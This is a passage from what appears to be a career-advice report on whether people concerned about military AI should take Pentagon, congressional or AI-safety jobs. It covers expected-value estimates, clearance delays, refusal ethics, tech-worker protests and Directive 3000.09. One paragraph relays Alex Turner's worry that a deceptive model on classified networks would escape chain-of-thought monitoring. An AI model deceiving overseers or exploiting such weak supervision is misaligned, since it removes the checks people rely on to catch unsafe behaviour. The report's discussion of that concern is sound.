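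For the civilian, it's the chance of changing the decision. Someone in an office that ignores them might have a 2% chance, while a trusted tester might have 20%, which raises the result from 0.24% to 2.4%. The same tenfold range for the committee staffer, from 3% to 30%, gives 0.25% to 2.5%. These ranges are assumptions too, but they suggest the difference between a good and a bad civilian office could easily be bigger than the one between the Pentagon and Congress.

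An applicant can often find out what sort of work an office does. In *Work with Us*, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, advertised for a Chief AI Architect with the words "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." The architect would make important technical choices, but the job probably wouldn't suit someone hoping to write testing rules.

The calculation leaves out how much each decision matters. On these numbers, the two careers would be equally valuable if the admiral's decision were about 2.4 times as important as the civilian's, which might well be true for nuclear weapons. The calculation also counts only one decision per career, so it undervalues committee staff who work on a new defence bill every year. Finally, it treats a success 30 years from now as equal to one next year, which is hard to justify for AI.

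### Clearances, careers and AI forecasts

Clearance delays are annoying but short compared with a career. In 2026, employees of defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. In both cases, officials took longer to decide than investigators took to investigate. These figures average all cases, whereas older ones covered only the fastest 90%, so comparing the two would exaggerate any slowdown. On the older measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) shows a government-wide average of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret.

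Clearance times may be falling. Officials at the agency that runs most background investigations say AI is cutting some checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) shows the investigation stage for the most sensitive jobs dropping from 157 days to 60. It also estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. Intelligence agencies are slower, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months.

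Whether any of these delays matters depends on when the important decisions about AI will come, and forecasts differ by decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100, but it used a demanding definition that required AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates are for different milestones, and OpenAI's is a company goal rather than a neutral forecast.

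Gower needed more than 30 years to reach his final post. Someone who became an officer in 2027 and had a similar career would get there in about 2057, so a long uniformed career would take too long even if the latest of these dates is right. A four-year stint would end in 2031, after OpenAI's target but about a year before the Metaculus date and well before 2050.

A civilian who gets a Pentagon offer in January 2027 but can't start without a Top Secret clearance might begin in September, six months before OpenAI's target date. On that timetable, the eight-month wait is a large loss, and a job in Congress that needs no clearance looks much better. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, the wait is a minor inconvenience.

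80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) advises against time-intensive prerequisites such as PhDs, especially for people who expect the key decisions in the next few years. Decades of military service would be a far longer prerequisite than any PhD. But 80,000 Hours also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, so a couple of years learning how the Pentagon works needn't be a waste.

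Whether general AI is forecast for 2032 or 2050 matters less to someone whose main worry is today's targeting software. The Pentagon is writing procedures for autonomous weapons now, so an engineer who wants to influence them needs to know how soon they can start work.

### People who already have a security background

A serving officer, an intelligence analyst or a Pentagon civil servant faces a different choice, because they already have most of what a newcomer would need to acquire. They know the institution, have colleagues who trust them, and often hold a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Pentagon needs only about two days to accept someone it has already vetted when they move to another of its organisations at the same level or lower. Moving to an intelligence agency may still be slow, since the U.S. Intelligence Community warns that an existing clearance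 may not speed up its process.

The worked example also changes for them, so advice meant for graduates doesn't automatically apply. Someone who already commands a submarine has Gower's 20% chance instead of the recruit's assumed 5%, which raises the result for the uniformed career from 0.5% to 2%. That is higher than the table's figures for both other routes, although a submarine captain would presumably also have a better chance than a newcomer of getting a good civilian job.

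AI safety organisations also want people with defence or intelligence experience. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advertised for a *US/National Security Specialist* to deal with the US administration and the defence and intelligence communities. Candidates needed a prior security clearance and at least six years' professional experience, including three in US defence or intelligence. The salary was $150,000 to $240,000. Palisade Research offers $140,000 to $180,000 for a *National Security Expert* in Washington to recommend policies to the national security community and argue for them. Daybook's advert for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor* in AI governance lists the Defense Department among the places where a good candidate might have worked.

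This pay is roughly in line with War Force salaries, so money alone needn't settle the choice, but the work is quite different. Palisade Research wants national security officials to understand dangers such as losing control of powerful AI systems, and treats autonomous weapons as a risk those officials already understand better. Someone who leaves a weapons-testing office for Palisade may do more about loss of control and less about autonomous weapons.

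The choice also depends on who else could do each job. The Pentagon may need a year to replace a tester who understands machine learning, but an AI safety organisation may have equally few applicants who have worked in defence. The job adverts show that there is demand, but not how hard the posts are to fill or what the people who get them achieve.

### Someone still has to be inside

People who favour joining can fairly reply that most of the nearby jobs only work if somebody inside cooperates. Congress can demand a report on autonomous weapons, but Pentagon staff write it and decide how candid to be. A research centre can design a better test, but an official has to adopt it. If everyone who worries about AI takes a job nearby, there may be nobody inside willing to work with them.

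Palisade's advert supports this reply. Its head of policy used to work in national security contracting and held a clearance, yet he wants a colleague with more recent experience "inside the building". The new hire would also have to judge when to draw on trusted relationships with friends and former colleagues. Inside knowledge evidently goes out of date, and those relationships are most useful while some of the former colleagues are still in their jobs.

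The reply shows that some insiders are needed, but not that any particular applicant should become one. The helpful official doesn't have to come from AI safety, since a general who distrusts unreliable software or a career tester with high standards may be just as willing to adopt a better test. The first sympathetic person in an office probably also helps much more than the tenth.

The advice to serve briefly has a weakness. If every worried recruit leaves after two years, people outside have to keep finding new contacts, and half-finished projects keep losing the person who cared about them. Short stints wouldn't be worth much unless a few people stayed much longer. The best candidates for staying are probably those who already hold a post with some authority, since they wouldn't have to spend 30 years reaching one.

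## The case for refusing

Some people who worry about military AI think they shouldn't take these jobs at all. Pacifists object to the work whatever rules govern it. Others would do some military work but won't build tools whose use they can't check. Most public statements of these views come from staff of technology companies in the United States and the United Kingdom who objected to their employers' military contracts. These statements are good evidence of people's motives, but weaker evidence of what happens when someone turns down a job in a ministry.

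### What refusers object to

An armed force exists to threaten and use violence, and a careful recruit still serves that purpose. Katerina Canyon of the Peace Economy Project makes this objection to the War Force drive, which she describes as technology "organized around military dominance". She is happy for the government to hire engineers, but wants them to modernise public benefits, strengthen hospitals and improve disaster response. On her account, an engineer who joins the Pentagon makes it more capable and leaves that work undone.

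Someone who believes countries need armies will reject Canyon's premise. Her point about lost talent is also weaker for one person than for a whole society, because an engineer who turns down the Pentagon could easily end up at an advertising company. But people who aren't pacifists can still worry about making the military more capable. Much of what a good engineer adds is speed and reliability, and commanders can use both in operations the engineer would hate.

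Refusers also worry that conscientious people make military AI work look respectable by joining it. Canyon thinks the Pentagon is trying to make military AI feel inevitable, prestigious and patriotic, and hiring a well-known safety researcher would presumably help.

Sofia Liguori had a similar worry at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where she worked on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes an interview in which she said she couldn't in good faith talk about AI that benefits humanity while ignoring what she called the company's complicity in genocide. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise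 that its technology is being used to harm civilians. If Liguori is right, research that is harmless in itself can still do damage by making the rest of an employer's work look better.

This argument applies mainly to people whose reputations would lend an institution credibility, because hardly anyone will notice that an unknown engineer has joined a testing office. However, a respected insider can also embarrass an institution by leaving it.

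Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work. Several of Google's senior people had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner argues that if they stay while the company sells AI to a military that wants such weapons, everyone who negotiates with them learns to ignore their promises. An applicant could partly avoid this loss of credibility by deciding in advance what would make them resign and telling people they trust.

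Withholding labour can also put pressure on an employer. A DeepMind researcher said that staff had only had influence by making controversial projects too costly to continue, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). One person who quietly doesn't apply for a Pentagon job exerts almost no pressure, because recruiters can't tell a refusal on principle from a lack of interest. Refusal is more likely to work if it's public, if many people do it together, or if the person refusing is very hard to replace.

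### George and the weapons laboratory

The argument that someone worse would otherwise take the job is much older than worries about military AI. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) through an invented chemist called George.

George has just finished his PhD and can't find work. His health is poor, and his small children are suffering from the strain of his wife going out to work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

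A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Consequentialists also hold people as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. So if George refuses, they would hold him responsible for the extra progress the other chemist makes.

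This answer relies heavily on the word "certainly". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the other chemist would do 10 units of harm in the job, George would do 7, and an empty post would do none. By accepting, George prevents 3 units if the other chemist would otherwise have the job, and adds 7 if nobody would. Leaving his family aside, and writing *p* for the chance that he would be replaced, he does good on balance only if:

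3*p* > 7(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 70%

If George could reduce the harm to just 9 units, taking the job would lower the expected harm only if he were more than 90% sure that someone else would fill it otherwise. After the Pentagon's recent staff losses, many applicants couldn't be nearly that sure. So a consequentialist can also refuse a weapons job, especially one that leaves them little room to limit the harm.

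Williams grants the certainty and still thinks the consequentialist answer is wrong. He doesn't rely on the guilt George would feel, because if taking the job really were best, a consequentialist would have to call that guilt irrational and give it little or no weight. He also doesn't rely on George setting an example, because George isn't prominent enough for others to follow.

Williams's argument is about integrity, by which he means the connection between what people do and the commitments they have built their lives around. Opposing chemical weapons could be such a commitment for George. A consequentialist counts it as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would lead to a better outcome. What George does with his working life would then depend on how zealous the other chemist is. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand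 that anyone give up such a commitment for that reason.

He also answers people who call this sort of refusal squeamish. George's discomfort expresses his belief that the work is wrong. Anyone who tells him to treat it as just an unpleasant feeling is asking him to adopt the consequentialist view without giving him a reason to.

Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. Williams supposes the consequentialist is probably right that Jim should shoot. A tester who could stop a drone from mistaking buses for troop carriers might be closer to Jim's position than to George's. But Williams also asks how much it matters that Jim's prisoners are actual people in front of him, and the tester will never know which passengers were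 saved.

The integrity argument also applies only to people with a commitment like George's. A committed pacifist in a testing job would have to set aside a conviction every day. An applicant whose main aim in life is to reduce deaths from military AI wouldn't betray that aim by taking the same job, and might betray it by refusing.

### How much each job contributes

George's laboratory does only one kind of work, but a defence ministry offers jobs that contribute to violence in very different ways. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to compare such contributions. Lepora (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Its degree depends on how direct, reversible and frequent the contribution is. Slim (2013), in a review of their book *On Complicity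 and Compromise*, adds how essential and central it is.

The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns this into a formula for blame:

*blame* = (*responsibility* × *badness of the wrong* × *contribution*) + (*responsibility* × *shared purpose*)

Responsibility for contributing to a wrong depends on whether people act voluntarily, know they are contributing, and know the act is wrong. A bank teller forced to help robbers isn't responsible in this sense, and so isn't to blame. Someone who knowingly helps can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, so an insider's private disapproval isn't a full defence.

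Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it helps in comparing jobs. Suppose a commander recklessly orders a strike on an apartment block that software has wrongly marked as a headquarters. The grades below are this report's rough judgements about that strike, not Lepora and Goodin's.

| Job | How essential | How direct | How reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting engineer | High if the software was the only source for the target | Very direct, with perhaps one hurried approval in between | The engineer can fix a fault, but the software stays in use after they resign |
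| Tester | Low if leaders would have fielded the system anyway; high if they needed a pass | Less direct, and often months earlier | A tester can correct a report before the system enters service |
| Policy drafter | Low for any one strike | Least direct, since lawyers and commanders decide in between | Officials can rewrite a policy, but strikes continue under it until they do |

The targeting engineer is the most complicit. A tester's complicity depends on the office where they work. One who reports faults honestly may contribute nothing to the wrong, while one who passes a dangerous system under pressure could be nearly as complicit as the engineer. The drafter's complicity is harder to judge, because a single permissive sentence can contribute slightly to thousands of strikes.

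An engineer might say they are less complicit in a strike that would have happened without them, but if they are that easy to replace, their good intentions probably don't change much either. By this reasoning, the best jobs are those where the weapon doesn't depend on the applicant but some restraint on it does. A tester with rare knowledge of how machine learning fails could be in that position.

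People who join can also answer refusers with an argument from Lepora and Goodin (2015), who think complicity can be wrong in itself and still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. That condition is demanding, and someone who could get the same testing standard adopted by working for a congressional committee doesn't meet it.

Secrecy makes these grades harder to assign, because people in classified jobs may never learn how others used their work. Under the formula, ignorance reduces responsibility. Turner rejects that excuse for people who knowingly accept the secrecy, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He has a point, since applicants can usually see before accepting a job that they won't be told how their work is used.

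### What happened after Google left Project Maven

The best-known test of refusal began in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post, according to *The Great Google Revolt*, and many of her colleagues feared the technology would be used to pick out people to kill. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned.

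Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. The company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Turner writes that these principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

The protest clearly changed Google, but it's much less clear that it limited what the Pentagon did, because Maven carried on with other suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that Palantir's Maven Smart System now helps military staff identify potential targets. Google's exit may have delayed the programme, but there is little public evidence of how long any delay lasted. Anyone counting the protest as a success for civilians would also have to show that Google's version would have been worse than Palantir's, and it might have been better.

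The staff protests at Google had one lasting effect. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a contract after the protests and might do so again. Turner, who quotes the report, had helped remind officials of that risk by recruiting nearly half of the 18 DeepMind staff who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Refusers hope to give companies this kind of reputation for unreliability, but it didn't stop Google and the Pentagon from working together.

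Google had been returning to military work for some time. It won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, according to Creative Collaboration's *580+ Google employees including DeepMind researchers urge Pichai* (2026). In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

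More than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported. They said staff would have no way of knowing how the military used it. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* puts Google's workforce at almost 195,000, so about 0.3% signed. The company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

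In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says the second protest failed partly because layoffs had weakened tech workers. She adds that after 2018 Google shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

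The technology had changed too. The 2018 dispute was about one contract for one programme, but by 2026 the question was whether Google's entire AI stack would become military infrastructure, as The Next Web (2026) put it. Staff can refuse to work on a drone project and keep their jobs, but anyone who improves Gemini improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon, so those who don't want to help the Pentagon have to stop working on Gemini.

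Turner tried to change the deal before he left. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it couldn't replace. He organised about 250 colleagues to petition Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a body to review contracts. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never told him what they thought of the proposal, though Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas.

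The final agreement said Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts said the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to comply. Turner concludes that trying to influence decisions from the inside doesn't work. His account is good evidence that a researcher with no authority over contracts can do everything right and still fail, but weaker evidence about people with real leverage. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave over the deal. If so, nobody tried the threat Turner thought most likely to work. Dean left later in the year, but hasn't publicly given the deal as his reason. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, which suggests that insiders sometimes had influence.

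### Resignations and a union drive

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March 2026, shortly after the company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. She had run hardware and operations within the robotics division, according to a correction from OpenAI in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). She didn't oppose military work in general and wrote that AI had an important role in national security. She objected that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026).

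OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Kalinowski's resignation was one of several pressures on the company, as other staff were protesting and customers were boycotting ChatGPT. The pressure may have improved the terms, but OpenAI kept the contract. AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed only hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's conditions, so a company that refuses can be replaced, just as a chemist can.

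Andreas Kirsch and Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and could see little of how it was deployed. Fortune (2026) had already listed the fight over defence contracts among DeepMind's troubles that year, alongside delayed models and the loss of prominent staff. The dispute evidently hurt DeepMind, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of the other troubles.

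Liguori came to think that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Some of her former colleagues in London are trying to form a union. They want Google to restore its old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Only Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind could vote on the plan in May, and 98% of those who did backed it. On 12 November their unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

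When Steinhorn (2026) published *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December, about 1,200 employees were due to vote soon on a union. The organisers think employees have unusual power because DeepMind would struggle to replace them. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If the lawyers are right, winning the vote wouldn't give employees a right to refuse military projects.

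The campaign has had one concrete effect. Liguori published a contract clause that barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend it. An amendment should help future objectors speak out. As far as public reports show, the campaign hasn't changed what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

These cases apply only partly to the Pentagon itself. Google could remain a successful company without Maven, but military work is the Pentagon's purpose. American federal employees also have no legal right to strike. A shortage of recruits could still slow a project or force officials to offer better terms, but they may instead buy from a contractor.

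### A military without sceptics

People who favour joining have a strong reply to these arguments. If everyone with doubts refuses, only people without doubts will be left to make the decisions.

The reply is weak as a claim about the whole institution, because a few hundred refusals by people from AI safety would barely change the outlook of an organisation as big as the Pentagon. It's much stronger for a five-person testing office where only one person understands machine learning.

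Militaries also produce sceptics. IBTimes UK reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the rush to deploy AI is compromising rigorous testing. But serving officers who share his doubts may find it harder to voice them.

Turner's essay contains one of the best arguments for having sceptics inside the military, although he wrote it to explain why he left. Developers look for signs of deception in an AI model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. Google's staff can't do this on a classified network. Turner expects that by default the military won't have people trained to do it either, which would leave a deceptive model with weak supervision and access to important systems. He hopes the military will develop the expertise. For that to happen, somebody would have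 to take jobs there, and they would need much the same skills as the people he is urging to take a stand.

Sceptics who take military or intelligence jobs also need the skill to influence how AI is used. When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, members of the effective altruism forum argued in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* about whether anyone should still recommend jobs there. One said the case for working at OpenAI had always rested on the need for a good safety team at a place that might build extremely powerful AI, not on trust in the company. Another thought that only people with proven moral resilience and the skill to build alliances should try, and doubted that most machine-learning engineers qualified. An engineer who disapproves of a targeting system but persuades nobody has given the military their skills and gained very little influence over how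 it uses AI.

Someone could also refuse only some military jobs, such as turning down targeting work but agreeing to monitor models for deception. Canyon would probably still object, since monitoring makes military AI easier to use, but anyone who judges jobs by their contribution could reasonably treat the two differently. The choice is easiest before accepting an offer, because managers can reassign civilian staff and officers can't normally decline a lawful order.

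## Whether insiders have shaped the rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the best public test of whether insiders can steer military AI. The person who led its drafting has been named, anyone can read the text, and the directive has stayed in force under four administrations.

### How the 2012 directive came about

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have named the members of Paul Scharre's working group. But the directive they drafted gives duties to the policy and acquisition offices, weapons testers, lawyers, the armed services and operational commanders, and Pentagon directives normally circulate among the offices they affect before they are signed. So the drafters probably had to win agreement from people who buy, build and use weapons, some of whom had little reason to want a strict rule.

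Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. According to a Federation of American Scientists account published that month, its guidelines aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on things nobody meant to hit. Possible causes included coding errors, lost communications, enemy hacking and misunderstandings between operators and machines. The drafters treated autonomous weapons mainly as a safety problem, and a pacifist would say they neglected the moral problem.

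Human Rights Watch first called for a ban on autonomous weapons only two days before Carter signed the directive, and the international campaign against them began in 2013. Outside pressure therefore can't explain much of the directive, so it is a clearer test of insiders' influence than most rules are.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) repeats the phrase word for word. This central requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile that chases a target a person has picked.

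The weapon must also pass rigorous checks of its hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more instructions. For example, a drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley for an hour shouldn't continue past the hour or move into another valley.

Most weapons that would choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials who don't run the programme, once before formal development begins and again before anyone fields them. Under the 2023 version of the rules, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of purchasing for the second. They look at how the design preserves human judgment, what happens if the weapon fails, how the programme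 will test it and whether lawyers think it is legal.

Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- defences that a crew supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, provided they attack objects and not people
- similar supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which the 2023 version added
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

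The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, though the laws of war still apply.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that isn't a weapon. The last exclusion matters a lot today because software that ranks targets for a human to approve is probably not a weapon system under this text. An engineer who worries about mistaken targeting could therefore work on that problem and never deal with the directive.

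### What it leaves open

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" who approves each attack, though people often assume it does. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points this out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He describes the senior review as "incredibly rigorous", but says a weapon that passes it can legally attack targets that no person chose individually.

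Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive, like the 2012 version, leaves unclear how much human judgment is "appropriate". American diplomats have defended this vagueness at the UN, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. They have a point, because requiring a person to approve each shot would disable a ship's missile defences but might be workable for a drone over a city.

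The rule's flexibility makes it harder for people to apply. A tester can fail a drone for hitting the wrong vehicle too often, because that is measurable. It is much harder to fail one for not leaving its operator an appropriate amount of judgment when nobody has defined "appropriate", and a senior official who likes the drone can always say the amount is appropriate.

Human Rights Watch also worried about exports, because the directive lets the Pentagon approve foreign sales of weapons that the United States would then no longer control. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic added that the directive binds only the Pentagon. The Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, doesn't have to follow it.

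### What would have existed without the working group

Many of the safeguards on autonomous weapons would have existed even without insiders' efforts. The laws of war, the Pentagon's legal reviews of new weapons and its independent testing office all predate its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Commanders also have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might attack their troops.

The United Kingdom is a rough comparison, because its defence ministry published doctrine on uncrewed aircraft in 2011 without Scharre's involvement. It defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No machine could do that at the time, so when ministers later promised not to build fully autonomous weapons, they ruled out almost nothing. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, and engineers could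 already build such weapons.

The comparison suggests that the Pentagon would have adopted some policy in the 2010s whoever had worked there. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the American delegation would have needed a position. Scharre's group probably made the policy arrive earlier, gave it a definition that applied to real weapons, and added a procedure. Useful improvements like these depend on whether the drafter understands the technology. It's impossible to tell from public evidence how much of the credit belongs to Scharre and how much to colleagues who were never publicly named.

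One British document is weak evidence of what Americans would have done. A less careful American group might have written something closer to the British version, or written nothing for several years.

### The principles, the revision and the declaration

The next important step came mostly from outsiders. In 2018, the year of the Google protest over Project Maven, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, under President Trump's defense secretary Mark Esper. AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the governable principle includes "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences".

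This episode supports the case for working near the military. Although the board's members had other jobs and no authority to issue anything, they wrote most of the text. But officials had to ask for it, adopt it and turn it into instructions. The protest at Google may also have helped by giving the Pentagon a reason to reassure engineers.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had joined the Pentagon to direct its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, then oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, approved the revision in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, analysed the new text, the first major update since his own version. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that it prohibited no particular weapon.

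The revision set up a permanent working group to support the senior reviews and required weapons that use AI to follow the 2020 principles, according to the Department of War's release. The 2012 definition described a weapon that acts without further intervention by "a human operator", which the 2023 version shortened to "an operator". This probably makes no practical difference, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

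Horowitz's counterfactual impact is hard to judge. Pentagon rules required officials to reissue, revise or cancel the directive after about ten years, so somebody would have revised it around then. He mostly kept the existing policy. Keeping it could still have been valuable if another official would have weakened it, but there's no public sign that anyone senior in 2022 wanted to.

Outsiders also can't see how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in October 2023, nine months after the update, the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The reviewers have not announced rejecting any weapon or sending one back for redesign.

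The State Department led the next effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023. Horowitz worked on it from the Pentagon and promoted it abroad. Under the Declaration, governments should check that military AI is lawful, test it, train the people who use it, make senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off systems that don't work as intended. Much of this closely resembles existing Pentagon policy, so American insiders had turned their department's rules into a document other countries could endorse. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

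The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has no inspectors or penalties. The original version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted this. The omission would have been a serious loss to anyone mainly worried about nuclear escalation.

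### How easily each rule comes undone

These rules differ a great deal in how much work it takes to get rid of them.

| Instrument | Example | Who can undo it | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, due until 2029 | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Votes in both houses, though officials can still comply grudgingly |
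| Directive | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Consultation inside the Pentagon, and a legal duty to tell Congress about changes to this particular directive |
| Memo | The Pentagon's 2021 responsible AI tenets | Whoever signed it, a successor or a superior | Almost nothing |
| Declaration | The Political Declaration | Each government that endorsed it, for itself | Embarrassment in front of allies |

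A memo can also lose influence without anyone cancelling it. Alissa Czyz directed a 2026 review of military AI for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she said of the 2021 tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and contrasted them with a department instruction.

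Presidential memoranda can be just as fragile. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum-25 on AI, and accompanying guidance barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so the nuclear language that officials had negotiated lasted less than 20 months.

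Congress had put a similar idea into the defence authorisation act it passed in December 2024, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The wording is softer than a ban, but it's still there because Trump's memorandum can't repeal a statute. That is a point in favour of congressional committee jobs.

Congress's laws on autonomous weapons mostly require the Pentagon to report information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets the directive's content. A secretary could delete the sentence about human judgment and still comply with both laws by informing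 Congress.

### Did the January 2026 memo drop human judgment?

The AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January is the first serious test of these rules under leaders who openly put speed first. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification.

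He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a passage on responsible AI, whose heading includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", he told the department to use models free of company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include standard language permitting "any lawful use". The Pentagon's AI office had to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

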